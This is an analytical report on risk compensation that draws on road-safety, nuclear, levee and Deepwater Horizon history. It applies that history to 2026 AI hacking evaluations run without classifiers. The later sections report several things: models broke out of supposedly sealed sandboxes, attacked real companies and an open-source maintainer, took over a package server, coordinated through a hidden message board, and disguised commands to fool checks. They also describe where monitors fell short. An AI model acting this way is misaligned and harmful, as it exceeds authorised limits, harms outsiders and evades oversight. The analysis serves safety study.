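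His supporters' favourite example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries immediately fell sharply, but accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. This fits the theory, because drivers felt less safe and took more care until they got used to the change. It fits equally well with a weaker theory, that people take more care in unfamiliar situations but have no target level of risk.

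Seat belt laws are harder for Wilde to explain. If people always returned to the same level of risk, these laws would not have lastingly reduced deaths in cars. Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis because occupant deaths fell by about as much as engineers had predicted, and later data up to 2019 still show a benefit. A defender could answer that the public's target level of risk fell over the same years. A serious weakness of the theory is that it gives no way to measure this target, so nobody could disprove that answer.

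A partial offset fits these studies better, because the roofers and the Dutch drivers did take more risks, but belts and helmets still save lives. The size of the offset seems to vary widely by device, from little or nothing for seat belts in the better studies to perhaps all of the benefit for the Munich taxis. The model of a developer's spending allowed either a partial or a complete offset, depending on how quickly extra safeguards lose their value. The evidence on individuals favours a partial offset but doesn't rule out a complete one.

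### Hedlund's four conditions

Vrolix explains in more detail the four conditions on which, according to the safety researcher James Hedlund, risk compensation depends:

- **Visibility.** People respond to a measure they notice, especially if they can feel it working.
- **Effect.** The measure has to change how the task goes, or how safe the person feels.
- **Motivation.** The person has to gain something from behaving differently.
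- **Control.** The person has to be free to change. Drivers have a lot of freedom, because the police enforce most traffic laws loosely.

The Munich taxis meet all four conditions. A driver can feel better brakes at every hard stop, has a reason to hurry and works alone. A seat belt meets the first condition much less well, because the driver gets no sign that it works until there is a crash. Several researchers in Vrolix's review argue for this reason that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that make accidents less harmful.

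An AI developer that runs a model in a sandbox clearly meets two of the conditions. It has strong motives to leave out safeguards, because doing so saves money and time and can make a capability evaluation more informative. It also has more control than any driver, because it usually decides itself which safeguards a test needs. Individual engineers have less control, because they may have to follow company rules.

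The effect depends on whether people in the company believe the sandbox is sealed. An engineer who does will feel safe running a model without its usual restrictions, but a colleague who knows about the package server may not.

Of Hedlund's factors, visibility is the one that may not apply to a sandbox. Everybody on the team knows the sandbox is there, and it appears in the safety case. But in ordinary use it is more like a seat belt than brakes, because a run looks the same whether the sandbox is sound or leaky. By Hedlund's reasoning, developers should therefore compensate less than taxi drivers do. They also get less correction. A driver who overrates his brakes may find out at the next junction, whereas a developer can go on overrating its sandbox until a model tries an escape route that the sandbox fails to block.

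On balance, the conditions suggest that developers are likely to compensate, but the conditions can't be used to estimate how much. They are rules of thumb that Hedlund drew from the same sort of studies, so they add no separate evidence about AI companies.

### Where the comparison fails

Drivers and roofers mostly risk their own lives. A driver who speeds up because he is wearing a seat belt can still die in a crash, and knowing this presumably limits how much faster he drives. A leaky sandbox mostly endangers people other than its developers. The closest parallels in this research are the pedestrian studies and the worry about aspirin bottles, where one person relaxes and another gets hurt. The usual economic reasoning about moral hazard implies that people compensate more when others bear the risk, but the pedestrian studies are among the most disputed and can't settle whether they do.

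The other difference is that the protection in these studies mostly worked. According to Vrolix, a seat belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat by 40% to 50%. Suppose it cuts a driver's risk by 45%, and he then drives in a way that raises it by 20%. His risk is

0.55 × 1.2 = 0.66

of what it was, so he is still about a third safer. If the belt were only a painted stripe on his shirt, the same change in driving would leave him 20% worse off. A partial offset is reassuring only when there is a real benefit to offset, and with untested containment nobody knows how large the benefit is.

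Vrolix describes a more general model by Klebelsberg, in which a measure improves safety if it increases people's actual safety more than their feeling of safety, and reduces safety if it does the reverse. For most of the devices above, changes in people's behaviour offset only part of the benefit. An untested sandbox could either improve safety overall or reduce it.

Finally, these studies are of individuals, so the person who feels safer is also the one who decides whether to take more risk. In a company, the engineer who trusts the sandbox may be a different person from the manager who would have paid for a monitor and the executive who approves the run. They could check one another, or each could assume that another had done the checking.

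## Industries that relied on one safeguard and gave up another

The early history of American nuclear power can show how an organisation decides that one safeguard makes another unnecessary, which studies of drivers can't. Regulators and companies argued about that question for years and left extensive records.

### Reactors move closer to cities

The US government built its first nuclear reactors in the late 1940s and early 1950s far from population centres, so that an accident would expose few people to radiation. Designers then began to put reactors nearer to cities and to enclose them in containment buildings, steel or concrete shells meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), an official history of nuclear regulation, describes these buildings as compensation for the closer sites. All but a few of the nuclear plants built in the country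 after 1957 had a containment building.

The regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), tried to work out how much distance a containment building could replace, but never succeeded. In 1959 its staff drafted rules that relied mainly on distance. The industry and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, objected that the rules were too rigid. The AEC settled for looser guidelines and judged each site separately, which left companies free to argue that better engineering made up for almost any location.

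Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, soon extended that argument to a site inside the city. In December 1962 it applied to build the world's largest power reactor in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. It had a strong financial reason to build there, because transmission lines into the city cost it $3 million a mile. The AEC's sample calculation implied that a reactor of that size should be 21.5 miles from the nearest population centre, but five million people lived or worked within five miles of the proposed site. The company offered a double containment structure seven feet thick, and its chairman said it could build such a plant in Times Square without endangering the community.

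The AEC's staff calculated that the plant would exceed the radiation limits after a major accident even if every safety feature worked as planned. They told the company that the site would probably be unacceptable, and the company withdrew its application in January 1964, citing the chance to buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, the AEC then informally kept reactors out of cities but was more willing to accept them near suburbs.

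Trust in containment clearly helped displace distance as a safeguard here, because the people involved openly accepted less distance in exchange for containment. But the motive was cost, and the regulators refused the most extreme version of the trade.

The companies' confidence also had limits. In the 1950s an earlier Consolidated Edison chairman said the company would not load fuel at Indian Point, its plant near New York, until someone solved the insurance problem. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so in 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover.

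### When reactors outgrew their containment

Companies began ordering much bigger reactors in the mid-1960s. Between 1963 and 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission issued construction permits for 38 units larger than 515 megawatts, although the industry's operating experience came from plants of about 200 megawatts or less. An AI developer has the same problem when it relies on a sandbox that has contained only weaker models.

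Doubts began with the pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the reactor's core. Experts had not thought it credible that a vessel could burst, so they had designed nothing to protect the public if one did. In November 1965 the advisory committee told the AEC that a burst was very unlikely but could break through the containment building. A manufacturer replied that the possibility was already zero. The AEC tightened its standards for building and inspecting the vessels, and by 1968 the committee was satisfied with progress on vessel quality but had seen less progress on designs that could survive a burst.

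In the summer of 1966 the committee had also raised a harder problem. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so if a large pipe broke and the cooling water drained away, the core could melt. In a small plant, experts expected the containment building to contain the results of a meltdown. But bigger cores produced more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. The molten fuel might melt through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor. The committee drafted a letter about this, but the AEC persuaded it to hold the letter back while a task force studied the question.

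The task force reported in October 1967 that nobody could be certain containment would survive a melted core. By then companies had chosen sites on the assumption that it would, and reactors can't be moved. The AEC came to rely instead on emergency cooling systems, which flood or spray the core with water to keep it from melting. An AI company would do something similar if it learned that its sandbox might not hold a stronger model and relied instead on safety training to keep the model from trying to escape.

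An executive at General Electric, which built reactors, suggested another trade, in which the AEC might make "compensating adjustments" to the equipment that limited the damage from accidents if plants were going to be better at preventing them. The AEC's staff refused. Clifford Beck, a senior regulator, told the commissioners that plants needed both kinds of protection until the chance of a major accident was negligible. Plants therefore kept containment, even though the experts no longer fully trusted it.

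### How little anyone knew about emergency cooling

The task force had expressed confidence in emergency cooling, but its chairman and a minority of members thought many of its conclusions were judgments rather than solid facts. Walker reports that some older operating plants had "virtually no" emergency cooling.

The AEC planned to deliberately break a pipe in a small working reactor in Idaho to settle whether the cooling system would save the core. In 1967 the contractor expected to start the nuclear tests in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC expected to start them in late 1974. Bad management, a redesign and stricter quality standards caused some of the delay. Money was also short. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, partly because the AEC was moving funds to a more advanced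 type of reactor that it badly wanted to build.

During these years the government's budget office asked why safety research should keep getting more expensive when the AEC was already licensing reactors it judged safe. The question was sensible for an office trying to save money, but the AEC's judgment partly depended on cooling systems that the research was supposed to test. The approval had become a reason not to check an assumption behind it. The AEC answered that it had issued permits to build reactors, not to operate them, and that many safety questions were still open, but it did not get the funding increases it wanted.

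In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four preliminary tests on a model reactor with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it ran out through the same break.

Nobody had predicted the result of these tests, so it cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to predict how real systems would behave. But the tests didn't show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. The model had one loop of pipe, while real reactors had two to four, so water that missed the core in the model might have reached it by another route in a reactor.

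Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also found that the metal tubes around the fuel could swell far more than industry tests had indicated, which might block the flow of water. Manufacturers said the tubes would survive as long as the core stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but Oak Ridge found that they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees. If the tubes shattered, the core could collapse into a mass that water couldn't cool.

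The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet, even from the congressional committee that supervised it, but the *Washington Post* published the story in May 1971. The next month the AEC issued interim rules that capped the temperature of the fuel tubes at 2,300 degrees and required manufacturers to assume that any water injected early in an accident would be lost. A few plants had to run at lower power. Walker concludes that the AEC acted so fast mainly for political reasons, before its own experts had finished their review.

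The argument continued despite the rules, and the AEC opened a full rulemaking in November 1971 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973, and the AEC announced new requirements that December. In *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?*, Leeper (1973) argued that computer simulations, verified by tests on various kinds of equipment, gave assurance that the systems would work. Walker also thinks the critics overstated the importance of the failed tests, and says the technical problems eventually proved solvable.

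That is a fair defence of the technology, but a weaker one of the AEC, which had approved dozens of large plants before it had the evidence. Still, this half of the story only weakly supports the idea that trust in one safeguard weakens others. Containment stayed in place, and the AEC neglected its testing programme partly because federal money was tight and it preferred another project. Its general confidence that its reactors were safe probably made the neglect easier.

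### Building behind levees

*Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), by the geographer Gilbert White, makes the classic argument that flood defences such as levees can draw people into danger. The defences stop smaller floods, so people build on land they would otherwise have avoided, and a flood big enough to get past the defences then does much more damage. White wanted governments to consider other precautions too, such as limits on building in flood-prone areas.

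Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, calls this the "safe development paradox" and uses it to help explain the losses in New Orleans in 2005. The federal government had supported better levees there after a hurricane in 1965. According to Burby's figures, quoted by Beatley (2009) in *Planning for Coastal Resilience*, officials justified the project by attributing only 21% of its benefits to protecting existing development and the other 79% to new development that the levees would make possible.

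The officials who approved the levees were therefore counting on people to move in behind them. Those figures were forecasts, but Beatley writes that massive urban growth did follow, helped by federal flood insurance.

Building more behind good protection can be reasonable. Suppose some land floods once in 20 years on average, and each flood would destroy $100 million of property. The expected loss is $5 million a year. A levee then cuts floods to once in 200 years, and people build until $500 million of property is at risk. The expected loss falls to $2.5 million a year, although a flood now does five times as much damage. But if the levee actually fails once in 50 years, the expected loss is $10 million a year, twice what it was with no levee.

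People who move in behind a levee can't easily tell whether it will hold, because its first full test is often the flood it was built to stop. During Katrina, several of the New Orleans floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the top.

It is hard to prove that levees cause the building, because governments tend to put them where they expect a city to grow, and some of that growth would have happened anyway. Mård, Di Baldassarre and Mazzoleni (2018) used satellite images of lights at night to study what people did after floods. In countries with little flood protection, people tended to resettle farther from the river after a damaging flood. In countries with strong protection, the study found no significant change. White would have predicted this, but well-protected countries are usually richer, and they may have cities too valuable to abandon after one flood.

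Other evidence suggests that protection doesn't always make people careless. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017) compared households with and without disaster insurance in Germany and the United States, and found no sign that the insured ones took fewer precautions. Insurance is different from a levee, and people who buy it may already be cautious. But protection may affect where people build more than how well they look after their homes. Local rules can also affect where people build, and Burby argues that comprehensive local plans can reduce disaster losses despite the paradox.

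Levees probably encourage some building, but the New Orleans figures can't show how much. The figures are better evidence that planners expected and welcomed the effect.

### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that was drilling it. Eleven workers died. The well had a blowout preventer on the seabed, a stack of valves for closing it in an emergency. As a last resort, a pair of blades in the stack was designed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well.

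The preventer had two control pods, so that one could take over if the other failed. In its 2014 report, the US Chemical Safety Board found two wiring faults and two failed batteries in the controls. The crew tested the preventer regularly, but the tests didn't cover the automatic system that was supposed to close the blades if the rig lost contact with the seabed. The Board concluded that the blades probably closed that night despite the faults. But the pipe had buckled, and the blades failed to seal the well. A committee of the National Academy of Engineering concluded that nobody had designed or tested the preventer for the conditions it probably faced.

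Earlier that day, the crew also ran a pressure test to find out whether the well was sealed. The readings indicated that it wasn't, but the people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation for them and carried on. The crew began replacing the heavy drilling mud, whose weight held back the oil and gas, with seawater. Then, for most of an hour, they missed signs that the well was flowing.

The inquiries don't establish that people took less care because they thought the blowout preventer would save them. Someone who misreads a pressure test and concludes that the well is sealed has no reason to think about the preventer. The presidential commission on the spill mostly blamed bad management, and noted that many of the decisions that raised the risk also saved time and money.

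The poor state of the blowout preventer is also ambiguous evidence. If the companies had been relying on it alone, they might have tested it more thoroughly, or they may have trusted it so much that more testing seemed pointless. The Deepwater Horizon had several bad safeguards, but it is not clear from the evidence that any of them was bad because of the others.

### How extra protection can backfire

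One response to accidents like these is to add more safeguards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which is about guards at nuclear sites, the Stanford University political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways this can make things worse.

The most familiar problem with relying on several safeguards is common-cause failure, in which one event disables more than one of them. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out most of the plant's backup generators. An extra safeguard can also introduce a new way to fail. For example, an additional security guard might be working for the thieves. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an insider, a team of ten has almost a 1 in 100 chance of including one.

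Sagan also worried about shirking, where people take less trouble because somebody else is responsible too. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of mistakes. Two equally careful reviewers would together miss only 1 mistake in 100. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, together they miss 16 in 100, more than the 10 that one careful reviewer would miss. The Nimrod's independent adviser, which approved a safety case without reading the reports, may have been shirking. In the hacking test, the people who run the sandbox might ignore a doubtful setting because they expect the monitoring team to catch an escape, and the monitoring team might give low priority to alerts from a machine it believes is sealed.

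Sagan uses the term "overcompensation" for when an organisation feels so well protected that it does something more dangerous. Building reactors near cities and houses behind levees are both examples. The overall risk can then rise even if every safeguard works as designed.

Sagan showed that redundancy can fail in these ways, but he didn't claim that it usually does. How often it fails depends on details such as whether the reviewers know about each other.

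### Drift

An organisation can also lose its safeguards without trusting any of them too much. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how managers are always under pressure to cut costs, while workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures push everyday practice towards the point where it becomes unsafe, which people often can't see until they have crossed it.

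Defence in depth makes the problem worse. If a plant has four safeguards and somebody skips one, nothing happens, because the other three still work. Skipping it starts to seem normal. Somebody in another department skips a different one, and again nothing happens. Eventually an ordinary mistake gets past all four, and investigators find that each shortcut seemed sensible to the person who took it. Rasmussen expected safeguards to decay like this wherever cost pressure dominated.

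*Unsafe at any AUC* links this "drift towards failure" to the way organisations calculate risk. They tend to assume proper maintenance when estimating how often a component will fail, but often undervalue maintenance and leave it out of their risk models, so the estimate can stay the same while the equipment gets worse. The paper also describes how Boeing, before the 737 MAX's fatal accidents, defended a new system on the plane by pointing to the system's success on a military aircraft, although the two versions differed in important ways.

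Drift and risk compensation can both leave an organisation with fewer safeguards, but timing helps to tell them apart. If trust in a safeguard caused the change, other precautions should weaken after it is introduced or after people come to trust it more. Reactor siting fits that pattern, because containment buildings came first and sites closer to populated areas followed. Under drift, precautions weaken whether or not there is a new safeguard. The Deepwater Horizon looks more like drift. Its blowout preventer wasn't new, but the Macondo well was weeks behind schedule and far over budget.

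### Where layers have worked

Layered protection works better than these examples may suggest. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and about half of its core melted. The emergency cooling system started, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the flow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission records that the crisis ended without a major release of dangerous forms of radiation.

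The containment building at Three Mile Island held. Experts had stopped counting on containment to survive a melted core, but the plant still had it because the Atomic Energy Commission's staff had refused to give it up in exchange for better emergency cooling. One accident can't show that containment would hold every time, but it is a good argument for keeping an old safeguard until the new one has been shown to work.

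Aviation is a better example of testing first and relaxing afterwards. American rules used to keep most airliners with two engines within an hour's flight of an airport, in case one engine failed. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration began to allow flights up to two hours away, and in 1988 it extended the limit to three hours. Airlines could use the longer limits only with aircraft whose engines had proved reliable in service. For the three-hour limit, the target was roughly one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours of running.

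As with the reactors, engineers offered reliable machinery as a substitute for distance. But the aviation regulators measured that reliability before they relaxed the distance limit, and they could tighten the limit again if engines started failing more often. Unlike the AEC, they could learn from many failures that did little harm, because airliners fly so many hours and a plane that loses one engine can usually land safely on the other. A company that wants to drop its monitoring because it has a better sandbox has no such record of harmless failures, unless it creates one by staging escapes.

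## AI evaluations run without safeguards in environments believed to be sealed

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI models had attacked real companies or people during hacking tests. OpenAI reported first, on 21 July, followed by Anthropic on 30 July and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, on 4 August. All three had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure how good the models were at it. OpenAI and Anthropic thought they had kept the models off the open internet. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, which makes its incident a useful comparison.

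Nearly everything known about the safeguards in these tests comes from the organisations' own reports. The organisations want to look responsible, so their admissions of safety lapses are probably more reliable than their assurances that the tests were safe.

### Anthropic's unnoticed internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar accidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. Anthropic found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model had broken into another organisation's systems.

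The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice machine and retrieves a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Anthropic, supplied the environments. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target and instead attacked a real company whose website shared the target's name. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the library's security system removed it. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

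All three models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its released products, because the company wanted to measure what the underlying models could do. It left their safety training in place and kept the tests on machines with no access to its customer data or sensitive systems.

Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test machines had no internet connection. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed until July. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped to expose the mistake sooner. Presumably nobody had made such checks, which would put this containment in the weakest of the positions described earlier, never having been tested.

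Anthropic also repeated the mistake in its prompts, which told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that came across a real company therefore had reason to think it was part of the exercise. Safety training is much less likely to stop a model from attacking a target that it treats as imaginary, so the false belief about isolation weakened two safeguards at once, a common-cause failure.

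The effect of the false prompts is less clear than it first seemed. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company says it should not have made such a strong claim. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

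Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Clear limits in the prompt would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but relying on them with Mythos 5 would have been unwise.

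### How long the break-ins went unnoticed

The July count was too low. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found some that it had missed in its first search. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The total is now seven runs in four incidents, the earliest of which went unnoticed for about seven months.

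Until late July, all seven would have counted as clean runs, because neither Anthropic nor the two victims it initially managed to reach had noticed the break-ins. Seven known break-ins among so many runs don't establish a low failure rate, because most of the runs may never have had an open connection and so can't show how often a model attacks somebody when it gets the chance.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample's size. If the sampling covered these tests and picked a random 5% of transcripts, as in the earlier example, it would have had about a 70% chance of missing all seven bad runs.

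In July, Anthropic said that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It had not made sure that this was the case. It also said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. In August, it said it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic made these statements after the break-ins, so they are better evidence of how it now understands the tests than of what anyone was thinking when they set them up.

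Anthropic was improving its security in other areas at the time. In April it had begun a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. While this work was under way, its models were attacking outsiders from machines that belonged to someone else. Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

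When Anthropic later examined recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach outside systems. It did find that models had made use of several configuration mistakes, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. These findings suggest that the setup is less reliable than the software, which is a reason to check the settings before every run. Doing so also takes much less work than looking for unknown flaws in the software.

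### OpenAI's warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's containment was more elaborate. Its sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, and the models got their software from the internal package server. In some tasks, the models could also fetch web pages through a controlled service. OpenAI says it designed these controls to balance security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

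For the hacking tests, OpenAI switched off its production classifiers and left out two other protections that its customers get: standing instructions for the model to stay within bounds and automatic review of risky commands. OpenAI still had security software watching its research network, but it wasn't running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests.

OpenAI has said that it tested the sandbox, but its technical report shows that people inside the company had evidence of leaks well before the attack on Hugging Face.

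| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, a model tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails |
| 12–13 May | Models begin leaving notes for one another on the server |
| 26 May | Models reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team sees both the notes and some disallowed internet access |
| 26 June | Models in a hacking test take administrator control of the server |
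| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning of the network. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the models crashes the server. Responders discover the takeover and shut the server down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Models reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An alert about an attack on OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the tests, and they connect the models to the Hugging Face break-in |

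From late May, at least one team knew that models had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI doesn't describe what the team did with this information. Anyone who still treated the sandbox as sealed after that was relying on a claim that colleagues had already seen disproved.

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is harder to defend. The responders had worked out that the models were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The warning may have seemed harmless to them because a hacking test is supposed to involve scanning a network. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

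The next warning did stop the work, but only for a couple of days. After the server crashed, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They removed the shared password from new jobs, blocked the flaws they knew about, and brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July. The company also reported one of the flaws to the maker of the server software. These steps were sensible, but they addressed only the route the models had used. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why the models' communication mattered. The people who had seen it in May and June evidently hadn't made this clear to them, a problem the mechanics who worked on the Nimrod would have recognized.

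According to OpenAI's timeline, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, and another succeeded about 35 hours later. Even if each attempt had a 63% chance of success, three in a row would fail about 5% of the time, so the failures were almost no evidence that the repair had worked. OpenAI doesn't cite the failures as its reason for restarting the tests, or describe any other trial of the new server against the models it was about to run.

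### What the leaks taught the models

A hole in a training sandbox can harm a model's behaviour even after the hole is closed. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when it appears to have completed a task, so a model that finds a forbidden shortcut may get the same reward as one that does the work properly. OpenAI found that models increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs that produced the research model behind most of the attack. It had also trained this model while the package server was leaking. The leaks may therefore have weakened the model's safety training by rewarding the kind of behaviour that training was meant to discourage.

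Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the models discussed on the message board. Models that couldn't find a legitimate solution kept looking for another kind. Removing the unsolved tasks would have been an easy precaution and would hardly have made it harder to measure the models' skill.

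OpenAI meant each copy of a model to work alone, so the message board also broke a second kind of containment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, meaning copies of a model working by themselves with software tools. About 1,200 of these agents used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

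Communication between models would change the calculations in earlier sections, which treated runs as independent. Suppose a company starts 10,000 runs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out on its own. It should expect about one escape. If the model that escapes can tell the others how to do it, there could be hundreds, and testing the sandbox with one model at a time would not have revealed this risk.

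Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the record of their work, in order to fool an automatic check that they thought would disqualify cheats. OpenAI doesn't seem to have had such a check. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors receive. Both could be true if the logs faithfully recorded a command while the sandbox ran a different one. A developer that plans to rely on reading transcripts afterwards should check that they show what really happened.

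These findings are the best outside evidence about any of the three incidents, but they leave much of OpenAI's account unchecked. The investigators spent six days at the company and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators report that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work didn't cover the leaks during training or OpenAI's own investigation, and they didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what its staff saw in May and why they kept the run going in June.

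### Internet access on purpose at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two simulated computer networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm. AISI acknowledges that the actions sometimes came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on an alert person.

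AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the models internet access. It wanted to see what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and the models needed to download tools. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test in real time. It also hadn't told the models to leave real people alone or to avoid using the internet against outsiders.

Several safeguards remained. The models kept their safety training, AISI's ordinary security monitoring was running, and a sandbox separated the models from the institute's other systems. None of the models tried to break out of the sandbox. It protected AISI, as intended, but did not protect anyone on the internet.

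Nobody at AISI could have thought this environment was sealed, so misplaced confidence in a sandbox can't explain the missing monitor. AISI was relying on the models' alignment training. It says that instructions about the internet hadn't previously seemed clearly necessary for models with that training. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is much the same mistake as trusting a sandbox because it held against weaker models, except that AISI overrated safety training rather than containment.

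Follow-up tests suggest how much that judgement depended on the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic reran the open-source case from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. AISI found that Mythos 5 often went ahead even after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. A tester who had good experience with one of the other models could easily have expected Mythos 5 to behave better.

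AISI also admits that a mistake in some of the prompts led the model to treat the task as having no permitted solution. That made the behaviour more likely, as the impossible tasks did at OpenAI. But the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had all the information it needed, so fixing the prompts wouldn't have prevented it entirely.

On 28 July, AISI's security software flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began examining the model's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. At OpenAI a month earlier, staff had investigated a warning and left the run going. But the unsanctioned activity at AISI had started on 25 July, so staff responded up to three days after it began. A live monitor might have prevented most of that delay.

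AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the models had the least restricted internet access in the tests where they were practising attacks. Realism was a respectable reason for this, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching the tests. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

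### What the missing safeguards would have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone back to see whether the safeguards they left out, or have built since, would have made a difference.

| Safeguard | What the company found afterwards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers against hacking | Would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July |
| Anthropic's classifiers for coding agents, which block dangerous actions | Would have blocked two of the three |
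| Anthropic's new live monitors | Catch this behaviour reliably |
| Anthropic's new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |
| OpenAI's production instructions and software for coding agents | Can cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the previous rate |
| OpenAI's automatic review of risky commands | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested |
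| OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning, as expanded since the incident | Would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in |

The classifier results are the least useful, although they sound the most impressive, because a classifier that blocks hacking would also have blocked the test. A more useful result would show whether a safeguard would have stopped the attacks on outsiders while letting the test continue.

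OpenAI's standing instructions look promising because they take almost no effort to add, and a rule against attacking other people's systems shouldn't stop a model from showing its skill on the practice target. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and the reruns of Mythos 5 are a reason for caution, since clearer evidence about its situation did little to restrain that model. Still, a developer would need a good reason to leave such a rule out.

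OpenAI's claim about monitoring is probably true but a little generous. It refers to the monitoring OpenAI had deployed by the time it published its report, after studying this attack thoroughly, and an attack is easier to recognise once you know what it looked like. Somebody would also have had to act on an alert. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and an early alert would have been much more useful under that rule.

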